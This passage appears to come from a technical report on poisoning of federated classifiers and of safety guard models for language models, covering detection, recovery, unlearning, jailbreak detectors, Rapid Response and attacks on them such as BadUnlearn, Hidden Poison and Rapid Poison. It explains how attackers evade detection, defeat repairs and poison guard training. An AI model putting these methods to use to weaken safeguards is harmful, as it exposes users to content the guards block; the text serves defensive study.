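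The method was weaker against attackers who poisoned only some rounds. When each hostile contributor attacked with a probability of 20% per round, FLForensics missed 35% of them. Jia and colleagues argue that attackers must choose between evading detection and having a reliable backdoor, since the backdoor then worked only 20% of the time. But that rate would still be useful to a spammer, who would get 200 of every 1,000 messages through the filter.

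The theory behind FLForensics also assumes that no honest update makes the wrong answer more likely. The honest gaming server breaks this assumption because it lowers the weight of "double your coins" without affecting unrelated posts. The server would get a high first score and a low second one, like the attacker. The coordinator should therefore inspect an accused server's labels before expelling it.

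### Retraining without the attacker

The most thorough repair is to remove the hostile contributors and retrain the model from scratch. This can be burdensome when contributors are phones, since each has to repeat all its work. FedRecover, the method of Cao and colleagues, saves most of that work by estimating what the honest contributors would send during retraining.

The server keeps every past model and update. It can't simply replay the honest updates, because contributors calculated them for the poisoned models. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the resulting models misclassified 85% to 90% of digits, close to random guessing. FedRecover therefore corrects each stored update $\bar{u}$ for the difference between the old shared model $\bar{w}$ and the recovered one $\hat{w}$:

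$$\hat{u} = \bar{u} + H(\hat{w} - \bar{w})$$

Here $H$ describes how the contributor's update changes when the shared parameters change, and the server estimates it from earlier rounds.

Suppose an honest server always moves a phrase's weight a tenth of the way towards 1.2. In the poisoned run the weight was 0.7, so the server sent an update of 0.05. In the recovered run the weight is 1.0. Each increase of 0.1 in the weight reduces this server's update by 0.01, so $H = -0.1$ and the estimate is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.02, which is exactly what the server would have sent. In a neural network the estimates are approximate, and errors accumulate.

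FedRecover limits these errors by collecting real updates from contributors in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also collects them whenever an estimate is abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, the scheduled updates take up about 222 rounds, or 11%. In one test on digits, 40 of 100 contributors had planted a backdoor that always worked. Full retraining and FedRecover both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1% and had an error rate of 7% on ordinary digits. FedRecover saved contributors 88% of the work on average.

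The server needs extra storage for this. Cao and colleagues needed up to 200 GB in their experiments and estimate about 100 TB for a million contributors who each take part in 100 rounds. For ten servers sharing a filter with 172 million parameters, the size used in FedMod, one round would take about 7.6 GB at four bytes per parameter, and a hundred rounds about 760 GB. If each server has only a few hundred labelled posts, full retraining may well take fewer resources than keeping that archive.

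Fine-tuning the poisoned model on trusted examples requires no archive. In the digit tests, this method needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, and it did much worse when their mix of digits differed from that of the training data.

### Attacks on the repair

Undetected attackers can sabotage FedRecover when it asks them for real updates. Wang and colleagues designed BadUnlearn, an attack in which some hostile contributors behave honestly during the original training and so escape detection. During the repair, they send updates that pull the new model back towards the poisoned one. The table shows error rates on digits when 20% of the remaining contributors did this. It includes UnlearnGuard, Wang and colleagues' own repair method, in the version that checks the direction of updates.

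| Combining rule | Poisoned model | After FedRecover | After UnlearnGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 23% | 24% | 6% |
| Median | 41% | 39% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 23% | 6% |

In a separate backdoor test with plain averaging, the trigger still worked 98% of the time after FedRecover and never after UnlearnGuard.

UnlearnGuard also estimates updates from stored ones. After the first five rounds, it requests a real update only if an estimate doesn't fit the contributor's recent history, so undetected attackers get fewer guaranteed chances to interfere. Wang and colleagues tested it only on digits, so their results need independent confirmation. As printed, their direction check would accept an estimate pointing the opposite way from every stored update, though this may be a misprint.

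Other recent methods need less storage. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) keep only a short window of the hostile contributors' updates. They use a substitute dataset to calculate updates that cancel the harmful directions, then continue training with honest contributors. On three datasets, they report results comparable to full retraining in far fewer rounds. *FedUP* (2025) removes parts of the network and needs only the models from the last round. Both methods require the coordinator to know who the attackers are, and an archive this small would leave FLForensics little evidence for finding them.

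### Removing poisoned examples from a trained model

When contributors send labels, the coordinator can delete the false ones and retrain on the rest. Machine unlearning is meant to take less computation than retraining, by adjusting the existing model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted examples.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and on a language model that classified film reviews. They gave the methods advantages including a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. None of the methods removed every kind of poison.

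The table shows some results for an attack intended to lower accuracy in general, with 2.5% of the images poisoned.

| Repair | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the remaining images | 86.7% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reverse the training steps for the poisoned images | 10.0% |
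| Retrain the whole model | 89.2% |

Continuing to train on clean images repaired most of the general damage, but it usually failed against attacks on particular images, even though the model's overall accuracy looked good. A coordinator therefore has to test a repaired filter on posts that the attack let through, as well as on the ordinary reference set.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poisoning is hard to undo. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also move it in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean examples doesn't move it back. The evidence for both explanations comes from simple linear models, and large networks may behave differently.

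Their test for leftover traces could help an auditor check other repairs. Before training, the auditor adds random noise to some examples and records the noise. After unlearning, the auditor measures how closely the model's sensitivity to changes in each example matches the recorded noise. If the model has forgotten the noisy examples, the average match should be near zero. Most unlearning methods did well on a standard privacy test, but the noise test showed that none had completely removed the examples' influence.

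*MUBox* (2025), a separate evaluation, also finds that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. Even full retraining can fail if the coordinator has found only part of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, warn that the remaining examples can bring a backdoor back. If 250 examples are enough to plant it and the attacker has sent 600, deleting half leaves 300, which is still enough. Schoepf and Foster's method works from an incomplete list of the poisoned examples and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

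### Records and privacy

Most of these repairs are impossible unless the coordinator started keeping records before the attack.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Every version, with its date, threshold and software | Restoring a version and finding when an error began |
| The contributions used for each version | Removing or relabelling them |
| Each contributor's past labels or updates | Tracing an attacker, and using FedRecover |
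| Test results for each version | Checking whether a repair worked |
| The servers that received each version | Recalling poisoned copies |

These records create a privacy risk because, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who breaks into the server after training could obtain the stored updates. The coordinator can reduce this risk by storing updates from only some rounds and deleting them after a fixed period. In one test, FLForensics still classified 97% of contributors correctly with ten stored rounds. With secure aggregation, the coordinator has no individual updates to store, so neither FLForensics nor FedRecover can run.

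Privacy law may also require the coordinator to delete records it needs for repairs. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note in *Hard to Forget* that, under strict interpretations, the right to erasure extends to models trained on a person's data. Honest contributors may therefore ask the coordinator to remove their influence from the filter. Cao and colleagues suggest that FedRecover could also do this.

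Attackers can exploit deletion requests. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attack in which someone adds examples that together have little effect, then asks for some of them to be removed. For instance, a scammer could submit 60 coin scams labelled harmless and 60 labelled harmful, then ask the coordinator to delete the correctly labelled ones. Marchant and colleagues study an attack that instead aims to waste computing power. Some unlearning methods make a quick approximate correction and retrain fully only when the estimated error gets too large. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that the attacker designs examples whose deletion pushes the error over that limit, so the coordinator has to retrain more often. A coordinator should therefore limit how often deletions trigger retraining, and test a version produced by deletions like any other version.

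### Copies that stay poisoned

Repairing the coordinator's filter doesn't repair the copies that participants already hold. A server that was offline during the recall, or has left the group, may keep using the poisoned version. The coordinator needs to publish a list of withdrawn versions and ask each server's operator to confirm which version it is running.

In a peer-to-peer scheme, a repaired server can be poisoned again by averaging with peers that haven't been repaired. Suppose it restores the weight of "double your coins" to 1.1 but then averages equally with two peers whose weight is still 0.9. Its new weight is about 0.97, and the scam passes again. The servers should therefore agree on a time to switch to the repaired version and refuse parameters from withdrawn versions. They also need to record which version each new version was trained from. Otherwise, a poisoned filter that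 was trained a little further would look like a new, clean one.

Servers whose classifier has a private part have to retrain that part after the repair. If a server added 0.25 to the poisoned shared weight of 0.95, its total was 1.2. Once the repair returns the shared weight to 1.1, the total rises to 1.35, and the server may start removing harmless posts about the coin game.

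## Safety classifiers for language models

A safety classifier, often called a guard model, checks a user's request before the language model answers it, or checks the answer before the user sees it, and blocks text that it classifies as harmful. Developers also train the language model itself to refuse harmful requests, but users get around that training with jailbreaks, which are wordings that lead the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that retraining a leading language model is slow and expensive, so its own defences are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A chatbot's operator can update a separate classifier much more often.

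Guard models need very low false alarm rates because most requests are harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts. A guard that misses 0.3% of the attempts and flags 0.1% of harmless requests blocks 997 attempts and 999 harmless requests. If its false alarm rate were 1%, it would block 9,990 harmless requests, and about ten of every eleven blocked requests would be harmless. Researchers therefore usually compare classifiers by how many attacks they miss at a fixed false alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 1%.

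### What operators share

Some companies publish finished guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Anyone can download its parameters and train them further on their own examples. These changes don't affect the published model, so a company that trains its copy on poisoned examples endangers only its own users. However, an error in the published parameters reaches everyone who builds on them.

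Researchers and operators also share examples of attacks. One source was JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. Such collections help defenders, but attackers can contribute to them, and the voters on JailbreakChat were often people who wanted the jailbreaks to work. An operator can also learn from users' reports of harmful answers and wrongful refusals, but users can abuse these reports in the same ways as spam reports.

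*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report from a meeting of more than 45 experts in San Francisco in November 2024, describes several obstacles to sharing safety tools and experience. Language models that companies offer only as an online service usually come with some built-in filters, but developers who use openly published models have to assemble their own from tools that often duplicate one another and don't work together. Sharing is also harder because people who moderate online platforms use different terms and lists of harms from those who work on responsible AI.

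Sharing examples exposes a guard model to label poisoning. Update poisoning is possible only if several companies train one set of parameters together. Researchers have simulated such joint training for language models, but this is not evidence that any company trains a deployed guard model this way.

### How quickly jailbreaks change

Piet and colleagues tested how long a jailbreak detector stays accurate. Their dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. A detector trained on the first month and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

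The researchers then retrained the detector every week without any new human labels. The current version labelled that week's requests, and the next version trained on those labels along with all the earlier data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining on correct labels. It worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each version to recognise nearly all of the next week's.

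The result depends on a good start and a capable model. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector missed at a 1% false alarm rate. The first three detectors started with a month of human labels.

| Detector | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on correct labels | Retrained weekly on its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with 3 billion parameters | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Same model, training only a final layer | 3.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |
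| Model a third of the size | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| First model, starting with one week of labels | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels made it worse in two of the four cases. An operator who trains only a final layer to save money therefore still needs human labels.

The method also fails against entirely new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tried two automated attacks that were not in the dataset. The weekly detector caught 10% of the prompts that produced harmful answers for one attack and 14% for the other. If 100 prompts of a new kind arrive in a week and the detector catches ten, it will label the other 90 as harmless, and the next detector will be trained on them. The effect could resemble label poisoning, even though nobody has sent a false label.

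For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording. When the chatbot gives a harmful answer, the detector replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the new answers. A reusable jailbreak will work for many of the questions. The detector caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two automated attacks. On the main dataset, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, many more than the weekly detector missed. The researchers suggest using it to point human analysts to new threats, since its false alarms make it less suitable for retraining a classifier automatically.

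Two features of the study probably make the problem look easier than it is. The researchers built about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from only 76 wordings on JailbreakChat, rather than collecting them from real use. They drew ten a day, favouring wordings with many votes or a fast-growing number of votes, and attached a different harmful question to each. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who does adapt could combine new wordings with slow poisoning, so that each new version of the detector is trained on the previous one's mistakes.

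The study also assumes that the correct label for a given prompt never changes. Its results therefore cover new wordings but not changes in an operator's policy on what to refuse.

### Turning one attack into a thousand examples

Weekly retraining needs a steady supply of examples, but a new jailbreak may do most of its damage in the first few days. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried to block a whole type of attack after seeing one example. They had a language model use the observed prompt to write similar attacks aimed at other harmful goals, 1,000 for each type, and trained a guard model on these attacks together with harmless requests.

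The researchers tested this on six types of jailbreak and three chatbots, with Llama Guard 2 checking the requests. After a single observed example of each type, the retrained guard reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions, such as the same trick with a different encoding, by a factor of more than 15. Generating more examples per attack helped much more than using a more capable model to write them.

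Peng and colleagues compared this with four other ways of using the generated examples. One had a language model write text patterns, similar to search terms, that block matching requests. After one example, the patterns reduced the success of attacks of the same type more than 15-fold, but were much less effective against modified attacks.

The retrained guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase may be larger for other chatbots, because the harmless requests in training and testing came from the same public collection, WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard had partly adapted to it. The researchers also prepared the modified attacks in advance, so the results don't show how well the guard would resist people who study it and adjust their attacks. The method also depends on the operator recognising a harmful answer after the chatbot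 has given it, so an attack that nobody notices produces no training examples.

Expanding each observed attack into many training examples also multiplies labeling mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless request as a jailbreak, the pipeline may turn it into 1,000 training examples, and the guard may learn to refuse a whole class of harmless requests. If that request were one of six marked as attacks, it would account for a sixth of all the attack examples.

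Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that an attacker could also get poisoned samples into the training data of such a pipeline and cause false alarms or misses on chosen kinds of input. They report that production systems, including the AI company Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, use Rapid Response.

Spot checks can easily miss a small share of poisoned samples. Finding nothing wrong in 300 random samples only rules out a bad share above about 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples. It is more practical to record which observed attack each generated example came from. A person can then review the few originals before a model generates variations from them, and the operator can delete a whole family of examples if one turns out to be bad. The generated text still needs checks, because the generating model can make its own errors.

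### Federated training of the language model itself

Most research on language model safety in federated learning studies the model that writes the answers rather than the classifier that checks them. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) simulated ten participants who together trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 to follow instructions. Seven trained on ordinary conversations, and the three hostile ones trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied.

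To measure the damage, the researchers sent the trained model harmful requests and had another model judge whether its answers were safe. In their summary, they report that safety fell by up to 70% and that six standard defences, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, improved it by at most 4%. In their main tables, however, the largest fall is 55 percentage points, from 66% safe answers to 11%. The defences recovered up to 5 points when measured by the judge model and up to 15 when measured by a cruder test that looks for set phrases. No defence came close to restoring the original level of safety.

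Ye and colleagues think the defences failed because honest and hostile participants were teaching similar behaviour. Both trained the model to answer questions in detail, but the honest participants used ordinary questions and the hostile ones used harmful questions. When the researchers compared the directions of the updates, those from hostile participants didn't form a separate group.

In their remedy, the coordinator trains the model further after joint training, using 1,000 examples of its own that pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. The coordinator doesn't try to identify hostile participants. This raised safety above the level reached without an attack, but part of that gain comes from the additional safety training itself. In a test with no hostile participants, the same treatment raised the share of safe answers from 43% to 75%. The remedy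 may also leave targeted poison in place, since continued training on clean data usually failed to remove attacks on particular images in the unlearning study described earlier.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, instead try to recognise hostile updates. Participants train only adapters, the small matrices that adjust a model's layers. Before the real training starts, the coordinator simulates honest and hostile participants and trains a simple classifier to tell their adapters apart. For an adapter change $x$, scaled to length 1, it calculates the probability that the change is hostile:

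$$s = \sigma(a \cdot x + c)$$

where $a$ and $c$ are numbers learned in the simulation and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The coordinator then gives suspicious participants less weight in the average.

In the version that worked best overall, each participant also trains a second adapter that is used only for this check and never enters the shared model. If the classifier flags a share $\rho$ of the training steps, the coordinator multiplies the participant's weight by $(1-\rho)^7$. A participant with three flagged steps out of ten keeps 8% of its weight. An honest participant with one false alarm in ten steps keeps only 48%, so the rule could heavily penalize participants with unusual data.

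The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge model rated safe under each of the two approaches, with three hostile participants out of ten. The honest participants' conversations come from LMSYS-Chat and WildChat.

| Test | No attack | Plain averaging | Best earlier defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat | 66.2 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 83.1 |
| Ye and colleagues, WildChat | 43.3 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 72.5 |
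| Tao and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat | 75.8 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 79.0 |
| Tao and colleagues, WildChat | 52.7 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 51.4 |

Tao and colleagues could separate updates that had shown no obvious grouping in the earlier study, probably because their classifier had learned from labelled examples of hostile updates. This advantage may not hold against unfamiliar attacks, since the hostile data in the simulation and in the tests came from the same sources. Tao and colleagues also note that all participants have to start from the same random seed, that a classifier trained for one language model may not work for another, and that the classifier's results become less precise as training continues.

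To cope with that decline, two of the three versions stop updating participants' weights after 20 of the 100 rounds. An attacker could presumably behave honestly for those 20 rounds and send harmful updates in the other 80. The version with the second adapter keeps checking participants, but each participant trains that adapter itself, so a hostile one could presumably train it honestly and still send a harmful update to the shared model.

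In *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the safety classifier checks the training data instead of the updates. The coordinator's server trains a classifier with 25 million parameters, small enough for a phone, to imitate Llama Guard 3. Each device then uses it to find harmful requests in its own data and replaces the answers with refusals. In a simulation where 40% of the data was harmful, the jointly trained language model complied with 31% of harmful test requests without this cleaning and 14% with it. When the harmful examples were deleted instead, the model complied with 26%.

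Cleaning the data made the model somewhat less helpful. The model trained on cleaned data complied fully with 94.4% of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, compared with 97.2% for the model trained on uncleaned data. More importantly, Zhu and colleagues designed the method for people who don't realise that their private data contains harmful material, so it doesn't stop a hostile participant, who can switch the classifier off.

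The table separates the studies by what they train.

| Study | What it trains | Who trains it | Role of the safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | Jailbreak detector | One operator | It is the model under study |
| Peng and colleagues | Guard model | One operator | It is the model under study |
| Ye and colleagues | Language model | Ten simulated participants | It only measures the damage |
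| Tao and colleagues | Language model | Ten simulated participants | It judges updates |
| Zhu and colleagues | Small language model | Ten simulated participants | It cleans each participant's data |

None of these five studies attacked a safety classifier that several contributors had trained by federated averaging. FedMod, the system for filtering Mastodon posts, is closer to that case, but its tests did not involve chatbots or adaptive attackers.

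### Caps and checks on shared examples

Any judgement about how well the earlier defences would protect a shared guard model, including those below, is therefore an inference from these studies and from work on other classifiers.

Caps on each contributor's examples should also work well for safety classifiers, but capping each company's total can discard important data. Suppose ten chatbot companies pool 10,000 examples of attacks, and the largest company supplies 9,000 of them. A cap of 500 per company reduces its share from 90% to 33%, but it also discards 8,500 examples, perhaps including the only ones of a rare and dangerous attack. A separate cap for each type of attack would preserve more of the rare examples.

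When the contributors are a few large companies that know one another and can sign contracts, fake companies are a small risk. The companies' users are a bigger risk. If anyone can open ten accounts with an honest company and send it false reports, the company may pass them on in good faith. Each company should therefore limit each user's contribution before adding it to the pool. If a pipeline generates more examples from observed attacks, the limit should cover both the observed attacks and the generated examples.

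The pool's coordinator can also check some supposed jailbreaks directly by running them against a test model, much as the second detector of Piet and colleagues does, and seeing whether the model produces harmful answers. The result doesn't depend on the contributor's honesty. A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a jailbreak that fails on one model may work on another. This check also can't show whether an ordinary-looking request is harmless.

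### Robust rules with few contributors

Robust aggregation rules matter only if companies jointly train a model's parameters, and they would probably protect a guard model less reliably than a phone keyboard's model. Krum, for example, needs at least five contributors to tolerate one attacker, so it offers no guarantee if only three companies take part.

Robust rules might still work for classifiers, despite the poor results of Ye and colleagues. In their tests, honest and hostile participants both taught the model to give detailed answers. In a classifier, a hostile participant who labels a common jailbreak as harmless contradicts the honest ones who label it as harmful, so the hostile update should be easier to recognise. This advantage disappears for rare attacks. If only one company has seen an attack, no other company's update contradicts its labels, and a median would ignore its contribution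 whether those labels are right or wrong.

Voting among separately trained guards may suit a few large companies better, because each may have enough examples to train a good guard alone. With three guards, a unanimous decision is safe against one hostile company. However, every request has to pass through all three guards, which takes more computing power and may delay the answer.

### Disputed policies

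Grouping contributors by language could help a guard model as it helps a post filter, but it would again give an attacker a larger share of a smaller group. Grouping by product is riskier because a jailbreak developed for a homework helper may also work on a coding assistant, and a guard trained only on one product's data would not learn from the other's examples.

Companies often disagree about what to refuse. Suppose one company serves security researchers and permits requests for code that attacks a computer, while another serves schools and forbids such requests. If both label requests "harmful" or "harmless", the shared classifier receives opposite labels for the same request. They could instead label the request's subject, "asks for attack code", because they agree on that. The classifier would then identify the subject, and each company would decide whether to block it. This requires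 a common list of subjects, and François and colleagues note that many competing lists already exist.

Separating the two decisions also makes policy changes easier. If the first company later decides to refuse such requests, it can change its own setting without relabelling old examples or affecting the other company.

### Reference sets for rare harms

The companies need a reference set however they share, but they can't build it from random traffic alone. If one request in 100,000 asks for help with a chemical weapon, a random sample would need about 30 million requests to include 300 of them, so specialists have to write most of these test requests. Even a perfect score is then only weak evidence that a classifier can handle requests in a style the specialists didn't think of.

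The test set also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. Random traffic contains few of these, and a guard that has learned to block certain words will wrongly block them. The set should include both kinds of request in every language the guard serves.

The companies should keep the most sensitive test requests secret from contributors and limit who can use them for training. They also need to repeat the tests when a component changes. The simulated embedding shifts described earlier suggest that an unchanged guard that classifies embeddings can fail after an update to the model that produces them.

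### The cost of delay

Staged release also works for safety classifiers, with one important limitation. Running the new guard silently alongside the old one is a good way to find false alarms, because harmless requests are plentiful, but a poor way to measure misses on rare harms, because several days of traffic may contain none. Developers have to measure those misses on the reference set.

Delaying an update to a guard also causes harm. Suppose a new jailbreak produces 100 harmful answers a day on a chatbot with a million daily requests. A full test of the updated guard takes ten days and a quick one takes one day. If the update works, releasing it after the quick test prevents 900 harmful answers. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the quick test misses a fault that raises the false alarm rate by one percentage point, and that the operator needs a day to notice and withdraw the update.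 The fault would cause about 10,000 wrongful refusals, so the expected number of wrongful refusals from releasing early is about 1,000.

Under these assumptions, the quick release is better if one harmful answer does more damage than 1.1 wrongful refusals. That is clearly true of instructions for a weapon but may not be of a rude joke. The calculation leaves out the chance that the update makes the guard miss other attacks. Such a fault could do much more damage and take longer to discover, because users complain about refusals but attackers don't report their successes.

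An operator can reduce this second risk by keeping the old guard in place while testing the new one. A request then reaches the language model only if both guards pass it, so a poisoned update can't let through anything the old guard would have blocked. The update can still cause false alarms, which the operator can limit by letting the new guard block only requests that resemble the new jailbreak. A text pattern like those tested by Peng and colleagues could serve the same purpose for a few days, and a person can read it before it takes effect. The operator should replace the old guard only after the new one has passed the full set of tests.
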